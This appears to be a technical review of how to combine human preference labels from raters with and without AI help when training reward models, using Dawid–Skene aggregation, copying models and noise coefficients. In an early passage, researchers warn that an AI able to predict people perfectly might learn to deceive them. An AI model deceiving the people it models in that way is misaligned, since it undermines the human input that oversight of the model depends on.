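Bridgers, Jain and colleagues defended the claim in an online forum against a commenter named Charlie, who objected that the claim is a convenient assumption for easy problems but fails on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts. They may even reject their own answer when asked to reflect on it and prefer the result of some other process, possibly an AI, which would be a paradox if people were always accurate about their values.

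The researchers replied by separating two meanings of accuracy. People can be wrong in practice about what their values imply, for example when they are rushed or poorly informed. But a value is a human value only if humans hold it, and an action that no human would endorse even under the best conditions cannot be in line with human values. The researchers conceded that "accuracy" was misleading and restated their claim to say that humans are by definition the *source of information* about human values, however hard that information is to obtain. Charlie accepted this version.

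The researchers and Charlie still disagreed about what to do next. The researchers suggested improving human input through deliberation, diverse expertise and AI help in countering biases. For instance, people might answer a series of questions, an AI might draft principles from their answers, and the people might then criticise the draft. Charlie thought this plan was doomed. Snap judgements may be an important part of being human, and people's conclusions shift with what they have read or how someone frames an argument, so it is unclear what "more accurate" would mean. Charlie preferred to have AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently capable AI could also predict what a human committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

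Bridgers and colleagues answered that checking whether the predictions are right still takes some human input, and that values change over time. They were also wary of letting an AI override human disagreement on the grounds that it knows best, and they warned that a system able to predict people perfectly might learn to deceive them.

Their restated claim is sound, and it rules out treating an AI's opinion as the final authority on what people value. But it does not settle whether assisted or unassisted labels should be the standard, because humans produce both. To choose between them, a developer needs a view about which conditions for human judgement count as "best", and Charlie's objection about reading lists and framing still applies there. The reply about checking predictions does give a practical reason to keep collecting some unassisted labels even if they are not the target, since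 a developer cannot tell from assisted labels alone how far the assistant has changed people's judgements.

### Two raters who change their verdict

For example, two raters might compare the same pair of replies about a sleep supplement. Reply A cites a clinical trial, and reply B says the evidence is thin. Both raters initially prefer A. One then reads a comment from the assistant that the trial does not exist, searches for it, finds nothing and switches to B. The other sees only the words "Suggested answer: B" and switches too, so the dataset contains the same label from both.

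The rater who searched for the trial has learned a fact about reply A that doesn't depend on what the assistant says. That fact also matters by standards the rater probably already held. For example, the labelling guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) list fabricated references and non-existent studies among the errors that typically outweigh a response's other merits. The rater could now defend the new verdict without mentioning the assistant.

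The change is therefore probably an improvement, but the search may have missed a real trial, or the assistant may have checked A's citation and failed to flag a worse error in B. A rater who accepts the comment without searching is also relying on the assistant's claim, just like a rater who accepts a suggested answer.

A rater who saw only the assistant's verdict, "B", learned only that the assistant prefers that reply. On a factual question, this can still be useful evidence if the assistant has a good record of accuracy on similar questions. But then the label is trusted because of the assistant's record, so it is in effect an AI label that a person has approved. There is no such record for questions of taste. The rater may have reread both replies and found a real fault in A, but we can't tell that from the label.

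One way to test why the raters switched is to give new raters, who have no assistant, only the verified fact that the trial does not exist. If they also prefer B, the fact accounts for the change. This is a better test than asking the original raters to explain the switch afterwards, because Wu's participants readily defended choices they had not made. When the assistant only suggests an answer, there is no comparable fact to give new raters.

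### The target that each method assumes

Each method in the following sections assumes a particular target. Aggregation models estimate a hidden answer that all raters are trying to report, and treat departures from it as error. That suits the medication dosage, but on a question of taste it can turn a minority's sincere view into a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that the way developers combine legitimate disagreement determines which interpretations reach the reward model.

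More elaborate error models do not remove the assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers could add parameters for each annotator and item to the Bradley–Terry model. They object that these parameters would treat a rater with no opinion and a rater whose opinion depends on the wording as differing only in how noisy they are, although only the second rater's answers carry information about values. Separate parameters for assisted raters have a similar problem, because they can describe how those raters differ from unassisted ones without showing whether the difference is an error.

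Reweighting and correction pull the labels towards a trusted set that the developer chooses. If that set contains unassisted labels, the correction removes the effect of bare suggestions, but it also works against improvements, such as when a rater switched after learning that a citation was false. If the set contains expert labels, the correction can keep those improvements, but only for the kinds of question that the experts answered. The choice also affects how the methods score, because a test against unassisted labels will favour a method that corrects towards them, even if those labels are wrong.

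Conditioning gives the reward model the assistance record as an input, which postpones the choice of standard until someone uses the model and sets that input. Coyne describes a similar method called jury learning, which models every annotator in a dataset and lets the user choose whose views decide the result, and in what proportions. Postponing the choice is useful because a developer could ask for assisted judgement on factual prompts and unassisted judgement on matters of taste. But the model can only reproduce the kinds of judgement it learned from. If assisted and unassisted raters all overlooked the false citation, neither setting will give the verdict of someone who had checked it.

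## How can an aggregation model give each type of rater its own error rates?

Suppose five raters have judged the same pair of responses, three with an AI assistant and two without, and they disagree. A majority vote counts all five equally. An aggregation model estimates how often each rater, or each type of rater, makes each kind of mistake, and weights the votes accordingly. It needs no answer key, but it assumes that every pair has a correct answer, so the method suits questions of fact better than questions of taste.

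Researchers developed these models for doctors, crowdworkers and search-engine judges. In the tests of the models described below, nobody grouped human raters by whether they had AI help, so the results apply to assisted labels only by analogy.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene proposed a way to combine several doctors' assessments of the same patients. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label for each true answer. A rater choosing between responses A and B might have this one:

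| True answer | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 85% | 15% |
| B is better | 25% | 75% |

If the two cases are equally common, this rater is right 80% of the time and leans towards A. When a developer shuffles which response appears as A, that lean can only reflect A's position on the screen. The table is more informative if the two options are instead "the longer response" and "the shorter response". It then shows a bias towards length, which might well differ between raters with and without an assistant.

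Let tᵢ be the true answer for pair i and yᵢⱼ the label that rater j gave it. Let ρ(k) be the share of pairs whose true answer is k, and Θⱼ(k, l) the probability that rater j gives label l when the truth is k. The model assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's label says nothing further about another's. This is conditional independence, and it turns the probability of a set of labels into a product over the raters who judged the pair:

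P(labels on pair i) = Σₖ ρ(k) ∏ⱼ Θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Anyone who knew the true answers could count each rater's mistakes, and anyone who knew the matrices could work out the likely answers. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they alternated between the two, using a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM). The E step takes the current matrices and computes the probability that each answer is the true one:

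qᵢ(k) = ρ(k) ∏ⱼ Θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ ρ(m) ∏ⱼ Θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

The M step takes those probabilities and re-estimates the error rates:

Θⱼ(k, l) = Σᵢ qᵢ(k) [yᵢⱼ = l] / Σᵢ qᵢ(k)

ρ(k) = the average of qᵢ(k) over all pairs

The bracket [yᵢⱼ = l] equals 1 if rater j gave pair i label l and 0 otherwise, and the sums in the formula for Θⱼ cover only the pairs that rater j judged. The formula counts each pair in proportion to its label probabilities, so a pair with a 70% chance of being an A counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. The steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

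Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, that EM guarantees only a solution that no small change would improve. The estimates can therefore depend on the starting point and may be wrong. A common choice is to start from the majority vote.

### Fewer matrices than raters

With K possible labels, a confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free parameters, which is 2 for a choice between A and B and 20 for a five-point scale. A dozen judgments from one rater are too few to estimate 20 parameters. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) describes two simpler versions of the matrix. One gives the rater a separate accuracy for each true label and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong labels. The other uses the same accuracy for every true label.

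Another way to save is to let raters share a matrix. If all assisted labels share one matrix and all unassisted labels share another, the E step stays the same and the M step pools the counts:

Θ_g(k, l) = Σ qᵢ(k) [yᵢⱼ = l] / Σ qᵢ(k), summing over all labels of type g

Each label has its own type, so a rater who uses the assistant only on some days contributes to both matrices. For a choice between A and B, the model has four error rates, two for each type, regardless of the number of raters.

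Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, tested the extremes and a compromise between them. They worked at a search-engine company whose trained judges rated tens of millions of search results for relevance, usually with one judge per result. To check the judges, the company mixed a small set of monitoring items into their ordinary work, and every monitored judge rated these items without knowing which they were. A reward-model team that can afford only one label for most of its pairs could do the same.

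Dawid–Skene used a separate confusion matrix for every judge, while SingleConfusion used one matrix for all of them. HybridConfusion was a compromise that gave each judge a matrix but added imaginary ratings to the real ones. On a five-point scale, each row of the matrix started with four correct ratings and one rating for each of the four possible mistakes. A judge's matrix therefore stayed close to this starting point unless the judge had many real ratings.

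One monitoring set had 6,008 ratings from 148 judges on 48 items, and a senior judge had supplied the correct answers. Giving each judge a separate matrix means estimating 2,960 error rates. When Liu and Wang kept only five ratings per item, they had 240 ratings to estimate them from. Dawid–Skene lost more accuracy than any other method as ratings became scarce, while HybridConfusion lost little.

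However, a plain majority vote came close to HybridConfusion on this set, which led consistently only with 30 or more ratings per item. The researchers attributed this to well-trained judges who mostly agreed. HybridConfusion's advantage was clearer when the models learned error rates on two thirds of the items and used them to label the rest, which is how a developer would use a monitoring set.

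Sharing one confusion matrix among raters who differ also causes errors. In a simulation with three judges of unequal skill, SingleConfusion was among the weakest methods, and it could not recover how common each answer was even with 3,000 items. Dawid–Skene performed best with 2,000 items or more, as expected, because Liu and Wang had generated the data from that model. HybridConfusion stayed above 90% accuracy even with the smallest samples, though always giving the most common answer would have scored 80%.

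*Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) takes a middle ground by sorting workers into a few clusters, up to a set maximum, based on how they label, and giving each cluster one matrix. In a simulation, 100 workers judged 1,000 yes-or-no items, and some workers gave mostly wrong answers. With 100 labels per worker, Dawid–Skene and clustering both stayed accurate even when nearly half the workers were mostly wrong. With 2 or 10 labels per worker, Dawid–Skene's accuracy fell almost to chance, while clustering remained more accurate. The gap was especially large when a few workers gave most of the labels, as often happens on crowdsourcing sites.

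The smallest of these tests somewhat overstates how well the clustering model works. It had 100 workers with two labels each, so at least 800 of the 1,000 items had no labels. The best any model could do on those items was guess the more common answer, which was right 70% of the time. With preference pairs in shuffled order, neither answer is more common, so the same strategy would be right only about half the time.

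The researchers also measured errors on three real datasets. Workers judged whether one sentence follows from another (800 items), identified birds in photographs (108 items) or named a dog's breed (807 items).

| Method | Sentences | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8.12% | 24.07% | 18.46% |
| One matrix per worker (Dawid–Skene) | 7.62% | 15.74% | 16.60% |
| One matrix for everybody | 11.37% | 19.44% | 18.71% |
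| Up to 2 shared matrices | 7.00% | 17.59% | 18.59% |
| Up to 10 shared matrices | 6.75% | 11.11% | 16.98% |

Using one matrix for all workers did worse than a majority vote on two of the three datasets. Using two matrices did better than using one on all three, but worse than using a matrix for each worker on birds and dogs. The differences on birds are small, since error rates of 11.11% and 15.74% correspond to 12 and 17 mistakes. The model's clusters were also fitted to the labels, whereas a division based on assistance records may or may not match how raters differ. A careless rater with an assistant may have more in common with a careless rater without one than with a careful rater who has one.

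Results were less encouraging in a larger comparison, *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019), which ran eleven methods on 19 crowdsourced datasets. Average accuracy was 82.0% for majority voting, 83.1% for Dawid–Skene, 83.5% for a version of Dawid–Skene that adds imaginary labels, and 82.9% for a version with clusters. Neither plain Dawid–Skene nor the clustered version reliably beat majority voting across the datasets. Confusion matrices helped where workers behaved very differently depending on the true answer. The matrices did badly where workers had given too few labels, or where some answers were too rare to measure the errors on them.

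For assisted and unassisted raters, the most promising design combines the two ideas. Each rater has an individual matrix, and the imaginary labels follow the average of the rater's type instead of one fixed pattern for everybody:

Θⱼ(k, l) = [ nⱼ(k, l) + s Θ_g(k, l) ] / [ nⱼ(k) + s ]

Here nⱼ(k) is the number of pairs with true answer k that rater j has judged, nⱼ(k, l) is how many of them the rater labelled l, and s is the number of imaginary labels. The first two counts come from the E step, so they can be fractions. Suppose assisted raters are right 80% of the time on average and s is 20. A new assisted rater who seems to have been right on 5 pairs out of 10 gets an estimate of (5 + 16) / 30, or 70%. After 100 right answers out of 200, the estimate is (100 + 16) / 220, or about 53%, and the average for assisted raters has little effect on it.

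The developer still has to choose the types. Raters' accuracy depends on what the assistant shows them, so a specific type such as "saw a suggested answer from version 3" is safer than "assisted". But adding types leaves fewer labels for estimating each type's average error rates, and the estimates for a very small type may be no better than those for an individual rater.

### Which labels can reveal the error rates

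It may seem suspicious that a model can grade raters without knowing any answers. The information comes from how often they agree. Take the simplest case, a choice between A and B with one accuracy a per rater, and let u = 2a − 1, so that u is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = u₁ × u₂

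The agreement rate between the two raters does not determine how accurate each one is. Agreement on 62.5% of pairs could come from two raters who are each right 75% of the time, or from a perfect rater and one who is right 62.5% of the time. With a third rater, each rater's accuracy can be worked out, because there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. Ibrahim and colleagues' survey gives the general result, which requires that at least three raters have judged enough of the same items and that their labels carry some information about every answer.

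Error rates are easier to estimate when all raters of a type share them. Suppose two unassisted raters agree on 62.5% of pairs. If all unassisted raters have the same accuracy, then u² = 0.25, where u is twice the accuracy minus 1, so they are right 75% of the time. If an assisted and an unassisted rater agree on 65% of pairs, the assisted rater's u is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6, which means an accuracy of 80%. With 1,000 pairs that each have two unassisted labels, the 75% estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

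Every term in these sums requires different people to have judged the same pair. If a project gives each pair only one label, assisted or not, it can fit the formulas, but the fit gives no information about error rates. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that overlaps between two raters at a time can be enough, provided that for each possible answer at least one rater recognises it reliably. Nobody knows in advance who those raters are, so the paper suggests assigning work so that every two raters share some items. The equivalent for rater types is to collect some pairs with two unassisted labels, some with two assisted labels and some with one of each. A pair with two labels of each type covers all three combinations.

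Agreement alone does not determine whether the inferred answers are correct or all reversed. If every u in the example were negative, all the products would be the same, but the model would reverse every answer and estimate that the raters are wrong most of the time. Developers exclude this solution by assuming that raters do better than chance.

The condition most likely to fail is that raters make errors independently. In the example, two assisted raters with independent errors should agree on (1 + 0.6²) / 2 = 68% of pairs. If they agree on 80%, something other than the truth is making them give the same label. Difficult pairs can have this effect because all raters tend to get them wrong, but they also raise agreement between unassisted raters. If assisted raters agree more often than difficulty explains, that suggests the assistant is influencing their labels.

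### When three votes are one

Suppose three assisted raters choose A and two unassisted raters choose B. Assisted raters are right 80% of the time and unassisted raters 75%, and before anyone votes the two answers are equally likely. Each assisted vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Each unassisted vote for B divides them by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If errors are independent, the odds are 4³ to 3², or 64 to 9, and the probability that A is better is

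64 / (64 + 9) ≈ 88%

Now suppose that the assistant suggested A and that all three assisted raters copied it without thinking. They supply one vote, the assistant's, which is also right 80% of the time. The odds become 4 to 9 and the probability is

4 / (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

The preferred response has changed although every rater has the same accuracy in both cases. The confusion matrices were already correct, so improving them would not help.

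The difference would affect the reward model. Its best-fitting score difference for this pair is log(64/9), or 1.96 in favour of A, if it is trained on the first probability, and log(4/9), or 0.81 in favour of B, if it is trained on the second. Using such probabilities as training targets also creates a separate problem, because they measure how likely A is to be better, not how much better it is. Twenty independent raters could push the probability close to 1 even when A is only trivially better, and the reward model would then learn a large score gap.

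*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) examines whether the probabilities that most aggregation methods return match how often the answers are right. In this example, if assisted raters always copied, A would be better in only 31% of the cases that the independent model scored at 88%.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study the same failure among language models acting as judges, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. They construct a case with three judges in which an aggregation model that has each judge's correct error rates, but wrongly assumes independence, picks the wrong answer with near-certainty. They also prove that adding judges may not help. In one setting, every judge does better than chance, but on some items the whole group shifts toward the wrong answer. An aggregation model that assumes independence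 treats this shift as overwhelming evidence, so its error rate stays above a fixed level even with infinitely many judges. One that accounts for the dependence between judges makes almost no errors.

Giving each rater a different assistant would restore only some of the raters' independence, and how much depends on which models they use. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more mistakes when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) traces such dependence among AI judges to shared training data, model families and later training.

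### Putting the suggestion into the model

Several published models allow for dependence between raters. Ibrahim and colleagues' survey describes one in which raters belong to groups, and each group has a hidden collective answer that is an imperfect version of the truth. Each member then reports an imperfect version of the group's answer. The software must first infer the groups from the pattern of agreement. In a simulation with dependent raters, the grouped version of Dawid–Skene was more accurate than the ordinary one. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead add a term for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to vote alike. On three real tasks with six AI judges, their method did better than majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

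With a good assistance record, a developer can skip the hardest part of both methods. The record already shows which raters saw the same output, and if it stores the suggestion, the group's "hidden" answer is sitting in the database. Let sᵢ be the suggestion for pair i. Assume that an assisted rater copies it with probability c and otherwise judges by their own confusion matrix Θ_A:

P(yᵢⱼ = l, given truth k and suggestion sᵢ) = c [l = sᵢ] + (1 − c) Θ_A(k, l)

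The assistant has a confusion matrix too, Φ, where Φ(k, s) is the probability that it suggests s when the truth is k. The E step becomes

qᵢ(k) ∝ ρ(k) × Φ(k, sᵢ) × ∏ { c [yᵢⱼ = sᵢ] + (1 − c) Θ_A(k, yᵢⱼ) } × ∏ Θ_U(k, yᵢⱼ)

where the first product covers assisted raters, the second covers unassisted raters with their matrix Θ_U, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. Assisted raters no longer have to be independent given the truth alone. They have to be independent given the truth and the suggestion, which is a much weaker requirement.

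Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe raters in nearly the same way in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. In their description, a rater reports a considered judgement with some fixed probability and otherwise gives a low-effort answer, such as one from a language model. They use this description to score raters rather than to infer answers, so combining it with Dawid–Skene still needs testing.

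In the five-rater example, let both the assistant and the assisted raters' own judgement be right 80% of the time. Assisted raters are then right 80% of the time for any value of c, but their votes are worth very different amounts:

| Copying probability c | Each vote that matches the suggestion multiplies the odds by | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 2.13 | 81% |
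| 0.50 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 43% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 31% |

The top row shows 97% rather than 88% because the model also counts the suggestion as a vote, and that vote is independent of the raters' votes when they never copy it. The verdict changes from A to B when c is about 0.63.

An assisted rater who disagrees with the suggestion cannot have copied it, so the model gives that label the full factor of 4 against the suggestion for any c below 1. At c = 0.5, one dissenting vote outweighs three matching votes, whose combined factor is only about 3.4 (1.5³). This is reasonable if raters dissent after checking. If some dissent because they misclick or distrust the assistant, their accuracy when not copying is below 80% and the factor should be smaller.

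### Estimating how often raters copy

Counting how often assisted raters match the suggestion is not enough to find c, because they would often have chosen the same response anyway. Let m be the share of pairs on which they would have done so. The share on which they actually match the suggestion is then c + (1 − c)m, and solving for c gives

c = (observed match rate − m) / (1 − m)

The developer can estimate m from doubly labelled pairs. Unassisted raters judge the same pairs as assisted raters but without seeing the suggestion, and the developer then checks how often they chose what the assistant had suggested. With the accuracies in the example, they would do so on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of pairs. If assisted raters match the suggestion on 84%, the estimate of c is (0.84 − 0.65) / 0.35, or 0.54.

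A copying rate of 0.5 produces the 84% in this example. The estimate is too high because assisted raters' own judgement is right 80% of the time, not 75%, so even without copying they would have matched a fairly good assistant on 68% of pairs. Anything raters learn from the assistance raises the estimate in the same way, because it looks like copying.

Figures from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment suggest that the problem is real. For raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgements, the formula gives c = 0.51 on sentences where the assistant was right (86% accuracy, against 71.3% without help) and c = 0.27 where it was wrong (about 45%, against 61.5%). A single rate of blind copying cannot produce both values. They would both result if raters copied the assistant on about 35% of sentences and judged the rest about 7 percentage points more accurately than unassisted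 raters. With two adjustable numbers for two observations, this explanation is bound to fit, but it is plausible that people both learned from the material and deferred to the assistant's judgements.

Jain and colleagues had an answer key, which most preference data lacks. A developer can estimate c more directly by asking for a judgement before revealing the suggestion, as the WhoSaidIt project did. Under the copying model, c is the share of initially disagreeing raters who switch to the suggestion. People may defend a choice they have already made, so this estimate could be too low for raters who see the suggestion from the start. It also counts people who switched for a good reason. If the suggestion came with evidence, a developer could show another group the same evidence without the suggestion, and count as copying only the additional switching among raters who saw the suggestion.

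The rate c probably also varies between raters and displays. The model can give each type its own average rate and pull individual rates towards that average, as it does with the confusion matrices. Where the assistant shows only search results or quotations, raters have no suggestion to copy, so c should be 0. Misleading quotations can still cause shared errors, which this model misses.

All of this requires a record of the suggestion each rater saw. Zhang and colleagues asked five language models to label the same items repeatedly and measured how much of one output's agreement with human labels another output could explain. A second output from the same model reduced the unexplained agreement but did not remove it, so rerunning the assistant later is a poor substitute for storing its original output.

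### Mistaking the assistant for the truth

Ordinary Dawid–Skene can give badly wrong estimates when most labels are copied from the assistant. Suppose every pair has three copied labels and two from unassisted raters, who agree with the assistant 65% of the time. The majority vote then matches the assistant's suggestion on every pair. If the algorithm starts from that vote, the M step estimates an error rate of zero for assisted raters and an accuracy of 65% for unassisted raters. The E step uses these estimates and returns the same labels, so the algorithm converges with every suggestion treated as correct.

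A better starting point would not fix this. Three independent raters with 80% accuracy all agree on only 52% of pairs, but these three agree on every pair, so the model can fit their labels much better by treating their shared answer as the truth. With the accuracies in the example, doing so makes the labels on a typical pair about twice as probable as they are under the real error rates. That advantage doubles with each further pair, so collecting more data strengthens the wrong conclusion. This can happen even when copied labels are a minority. With two copied labels and three unassisted ones, treating the assistant's answers as the truth still fits better than the real error rates, by a factor of about 1.5 per pair.

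Dawid–Skene performed poorly in a simulation that Zhang and colleagues based on real preference labels. They replaced up to a fifth of the raters with simulated ones who always reported a language model's choice, and others with simulated raters who answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often Dawid–Skene rated a real person as more reliable than a simulated rater. When the copied labels came from GPT-4, Dawid–Skene did so 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and 41% of the time or less in the worst tenth of trials. The random and repetitive raters account for some of these failures, but performance fell markedly as the share of raters copying the language model grew.

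Recording the suggestion makes it possible to model the agreement as copying, but the agreement could also mean that the assistant is always right. Labels from unassisted raters can distinguish these explanations if two of those raters have judged the same pair. If the assistant were always right and unassisted raters were right 65% of the time, two of them would agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs. In the example they agree on 62.5%, and the extra agreement has to come from something that both people noticed and the assistant did not.

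Such a comparison is impossible when each pair has only one unassisted label and the assisted raters always copy the AI. The two explanations then fit equally well, however many assisted labels the developer buys. If the task has pairs with known answers, a few of them would also settle the question.

The same reasoning can mislead in the other direction. Suppose unassisted raters keep preferring responses with impressive citations that the assistant correctly flags as false. The unassisted raters then agree with one another because they share a mistake. Unless someone checks the citations, the model can't distinguish this from agreement on the truth, so it lowers its estimate of the assistant's accuracy and discounts the assisted raters who followed it.

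## How can the reward model learn how noisy each source is?

Aggregation models require labels from several people for the same pair, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard preference dataset as having a single label per pair.

A reward model makes it possible to compare the two sources even when each pair has only one label, because it scores every response with the same function. Suppose unassisted raters have judged many pairs in which one response cites a study that does not exist, and the reward model has learned to score such responses lower. It can then predict the choice on a new pair that only an assisted rater has judged, and that prediction can replace the missing second label. If assisted labels match these predictions less often than unassisted labels do on similar pairs, the assisted labels are noisier, at least as measured by the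 shared scores.

The methods below estimate a noise level for each rater or simulated expert, not for assisted and unassisted raters as groups, so their results also apply here only by analogy.

### Two models of a noisy source

Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. The Bradley–Terry model gives everyone the same probability of preferring A, σ(d). The *flip model* adds a chance of reporting the opposite. Source k reports the preference that the Bradley–Terry model generates with probability qₖ, and reverses it otherwise:

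P(source k prefers A) = qₖ σ(d) + (1 − qₖ) σ(−d)

Crowd-BT uses this form. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method to combine crowdworkers' comparisons into a ranking while learning the quality of each worker. Crowd-BT stores a separate score for each item on a fixed list, whereas a reward model computes scores from the text and can therefore also score responses that nobody has judged.

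The *scaled model* multiplies the score difference by a coefficient for the source:

P(source k prefers A) = σ(αₖ d)

A coefficient of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0 makes either choice equally likely, and a negative value describes a source that tends to prefer the lower-scored response.

Take a score difference of 2, for which the ordinary model gives 88%. With q = 0.9 the flip model gives 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119, or about 0.80. With α = 0.5 the scaled model gives σ(1), or about 0.73. The two models differ more in shape than these figures suggest:

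| Score difference | Ordinary model | Flip model, q = 0.9 | Scaled model, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 98% |

The flip model assumes that a tenth of labels are reversed no matter how obvious the answer is, which fits errors from misclicks and inattention. Under the scaled model, the extra mistakes fall mostly on close pairs and nearly vanish on obvious ones, as they would for raters who pay attention but cannot see fine differences. If a rater copies suggestions without reading the responses, the errors fit the flip model more closely, because a wrong suggestion produces a wrong label even on an easy pair.

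The choice also affects training. Suppose a label contradicts a score difference of 8. Its loss is about 8 in the ordinary model, 4 in the scaled model and 2.3 in the flip model. The flip model's loss hardly changes if the difference grows further, so a label that contradicts a very large difference has almost no effect on the scores. In the scaled model, such a label still has about half the effect it would have in the ordinary model.

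Liu, Wang and colleagues use a special case of the flip model in which the annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. This is the same as setting q = (1 + η) / 2, so a q of 0.9 describes an annotator who is careful 80% of the time.

They also show why close pairs provide so little information about a rater. If people split evenly on a pair, careful labels and coin flips look the same. If the reward model's probabilities were exactly right and the true q were 0.9, estimating q with a standard error of 3 percentage points would take about 165 labels on pairs where the reward model gives one response a 95% chance, but about 27,600 on pairs where it gives one response 55%. On three real datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that a checker would need 100 to 500 labels from each annotator to tell careful from careless work with tolerable error. They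 assumed the checker knew the true preference rates, so real checkers would need more. One value for each type of rater would be easier to estimate, as with shared confusion matrices.

The paper proposes showing a rater the same pair twice and counting how often the two answers agree. This requires no expert or second rater. It could be misleading for assisted raters, because someone who copies the same suggestion both times will look perfectly consistent.

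### Learning a coefficient for each source

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST, DON'T TRUST, OR FLIP*, apply the scaled model to simulated robots and animals that learn to move from comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns one reward function R and one coefficient for each expert by making a single loss small:

loss(R, α) = −Σ log σ( αₖ [ R(preferred) − R(rejected) ] )

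The sum covers every label, and k is the expert who gave it. The slope of the loss with respect to one expert's coefficient is

∂loss / ∂αₖ = Σ [ σ(αₖ d) − y ] d

where y is 1 if the expert chose the first option and 0 if not, and the sum covers that expert's labels. Each term multiplies the error in the prediction by the score difference. Suppose an expert's coefficient is 1 and every pair has a score difference of 2. The model predicts that the expert will choose the higher-scored option 88% of the time, but the expert does so only 73% of the time. The average slope is (0.88 − 0.73) × 2 = 0.30, so training lowers the coefficient, and it settles at 0.5. An expert who guesses ends up near 0, and one who usually picks the lower-scored option ends up below 0, which makes the model read those labels in reverse.

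The likelihood depends only on the products αₖd, so the labels do not fix the scale or sign of the score difference d. A difference of 2 with a coefficient of 0.5 gives the same prediction as a difference of 1 with a coefficient of 1, and as a difference of −2 with a coefficient of −0.5. The sign matters because a system trained on the reversed reward would learn to do the opposite of what people wanted.

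Hosseini and colleagues fix the scale by limiting the size of the coefficients and dividing them by the largest. To fix the sign, they start training with all scores at zero and all coefficients equal, so the first step fits the labels as if every expert were equally good. If reliable experts outnumber those who consistently choose the worse option, the scores start in the right direction, and the coefficients then diverge to reflect each expert's reliability. If the consistently wrong experts outnumber the reliable ones, the procedure learns the reversed reward.

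Tests with artificial data showed that the method's success depends heavily on these conditions. With three reliable experts and a fourth who either guessed or reversed their answers, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs when the scores started at zero. When the scores started at large random values, it succeeded in only 18% of runs if the fourth expert guessed and 36% if the fourth reversed their answers. With one reliable expert and three who reversed their answers, starting at zero failed every time. Across every mixture of ten experts in which reliable ones outnumbered those who reversed their answers, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

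The four experts in the control tasks were also simulated. On Sweep-Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a hole, one of the four experts gave reversed preferences. TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, reached about half that rate, and PEBBLE, which treats all labels alike, stayed near zero. On a running task with the same mix of experts, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570.

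When the fourth expert guessed instead of answering in reverse, all the methods learned and the gaps between them narrowed. In a walking task with 500 comparisons and five experts, two reliable and three guessing, the method scored 263. Replacing one of the guessers with an expert who answered in reverse raised the score to 533. Much of the method's advantage comes from raters who consistently prefer the worse response, and a labelling project will seldom employ such raters. This matters for assisted labels, because an assistant is far more likely to make some raters careless than to make them answer in reverse.

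Hosseini and colleagues also tried the flip model with the same reward network. It learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 compared with 950 for the scaled version, and later became unstable. The simulated experts had coefficients of 1, 0 or −1, and at those values the scaled model matches the flip model with q at 1, 0.5 or 0. The comparison therefore tested which version was easier to train and gives no evidence about which describes people better.

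The experts in the control tasks never judged the same pairs, as in a dataset with one label per pair, but the proof that labels determine the coefficients, up to scale and sign, requires experts to share some pairs. Without overlap, a sufficiently flexible reward function could double the score differences on one expert's pairs, and halving that expert's coefficient would leave the fit unchanged. In practice, a reward function cannot do this because changing its scores on one set of pairs also changes them elsewhere. This protection is much weaker if a developer uses the assistant only for a particular kind of prompt. Having both assisted and unassisted raters label some pairs of that kind would restore it.

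### Fixing the coefficient for unassisted raters

With two sources, a developer could set the coefficient for unassisted raters to 1 and learn only the coefficient for assisted raters, α_A. Unassisted raters then prefer response A with probability σ(d), and assisted raters with probability σ(α_A d).

This fixes the scale, so a score difference of 2 means that 88% of unassisted raters would prefer the higher-scored response, whatever the assisted raters do. The scale matters in practice because doubling all the scores affects the AI system's training in the same way as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

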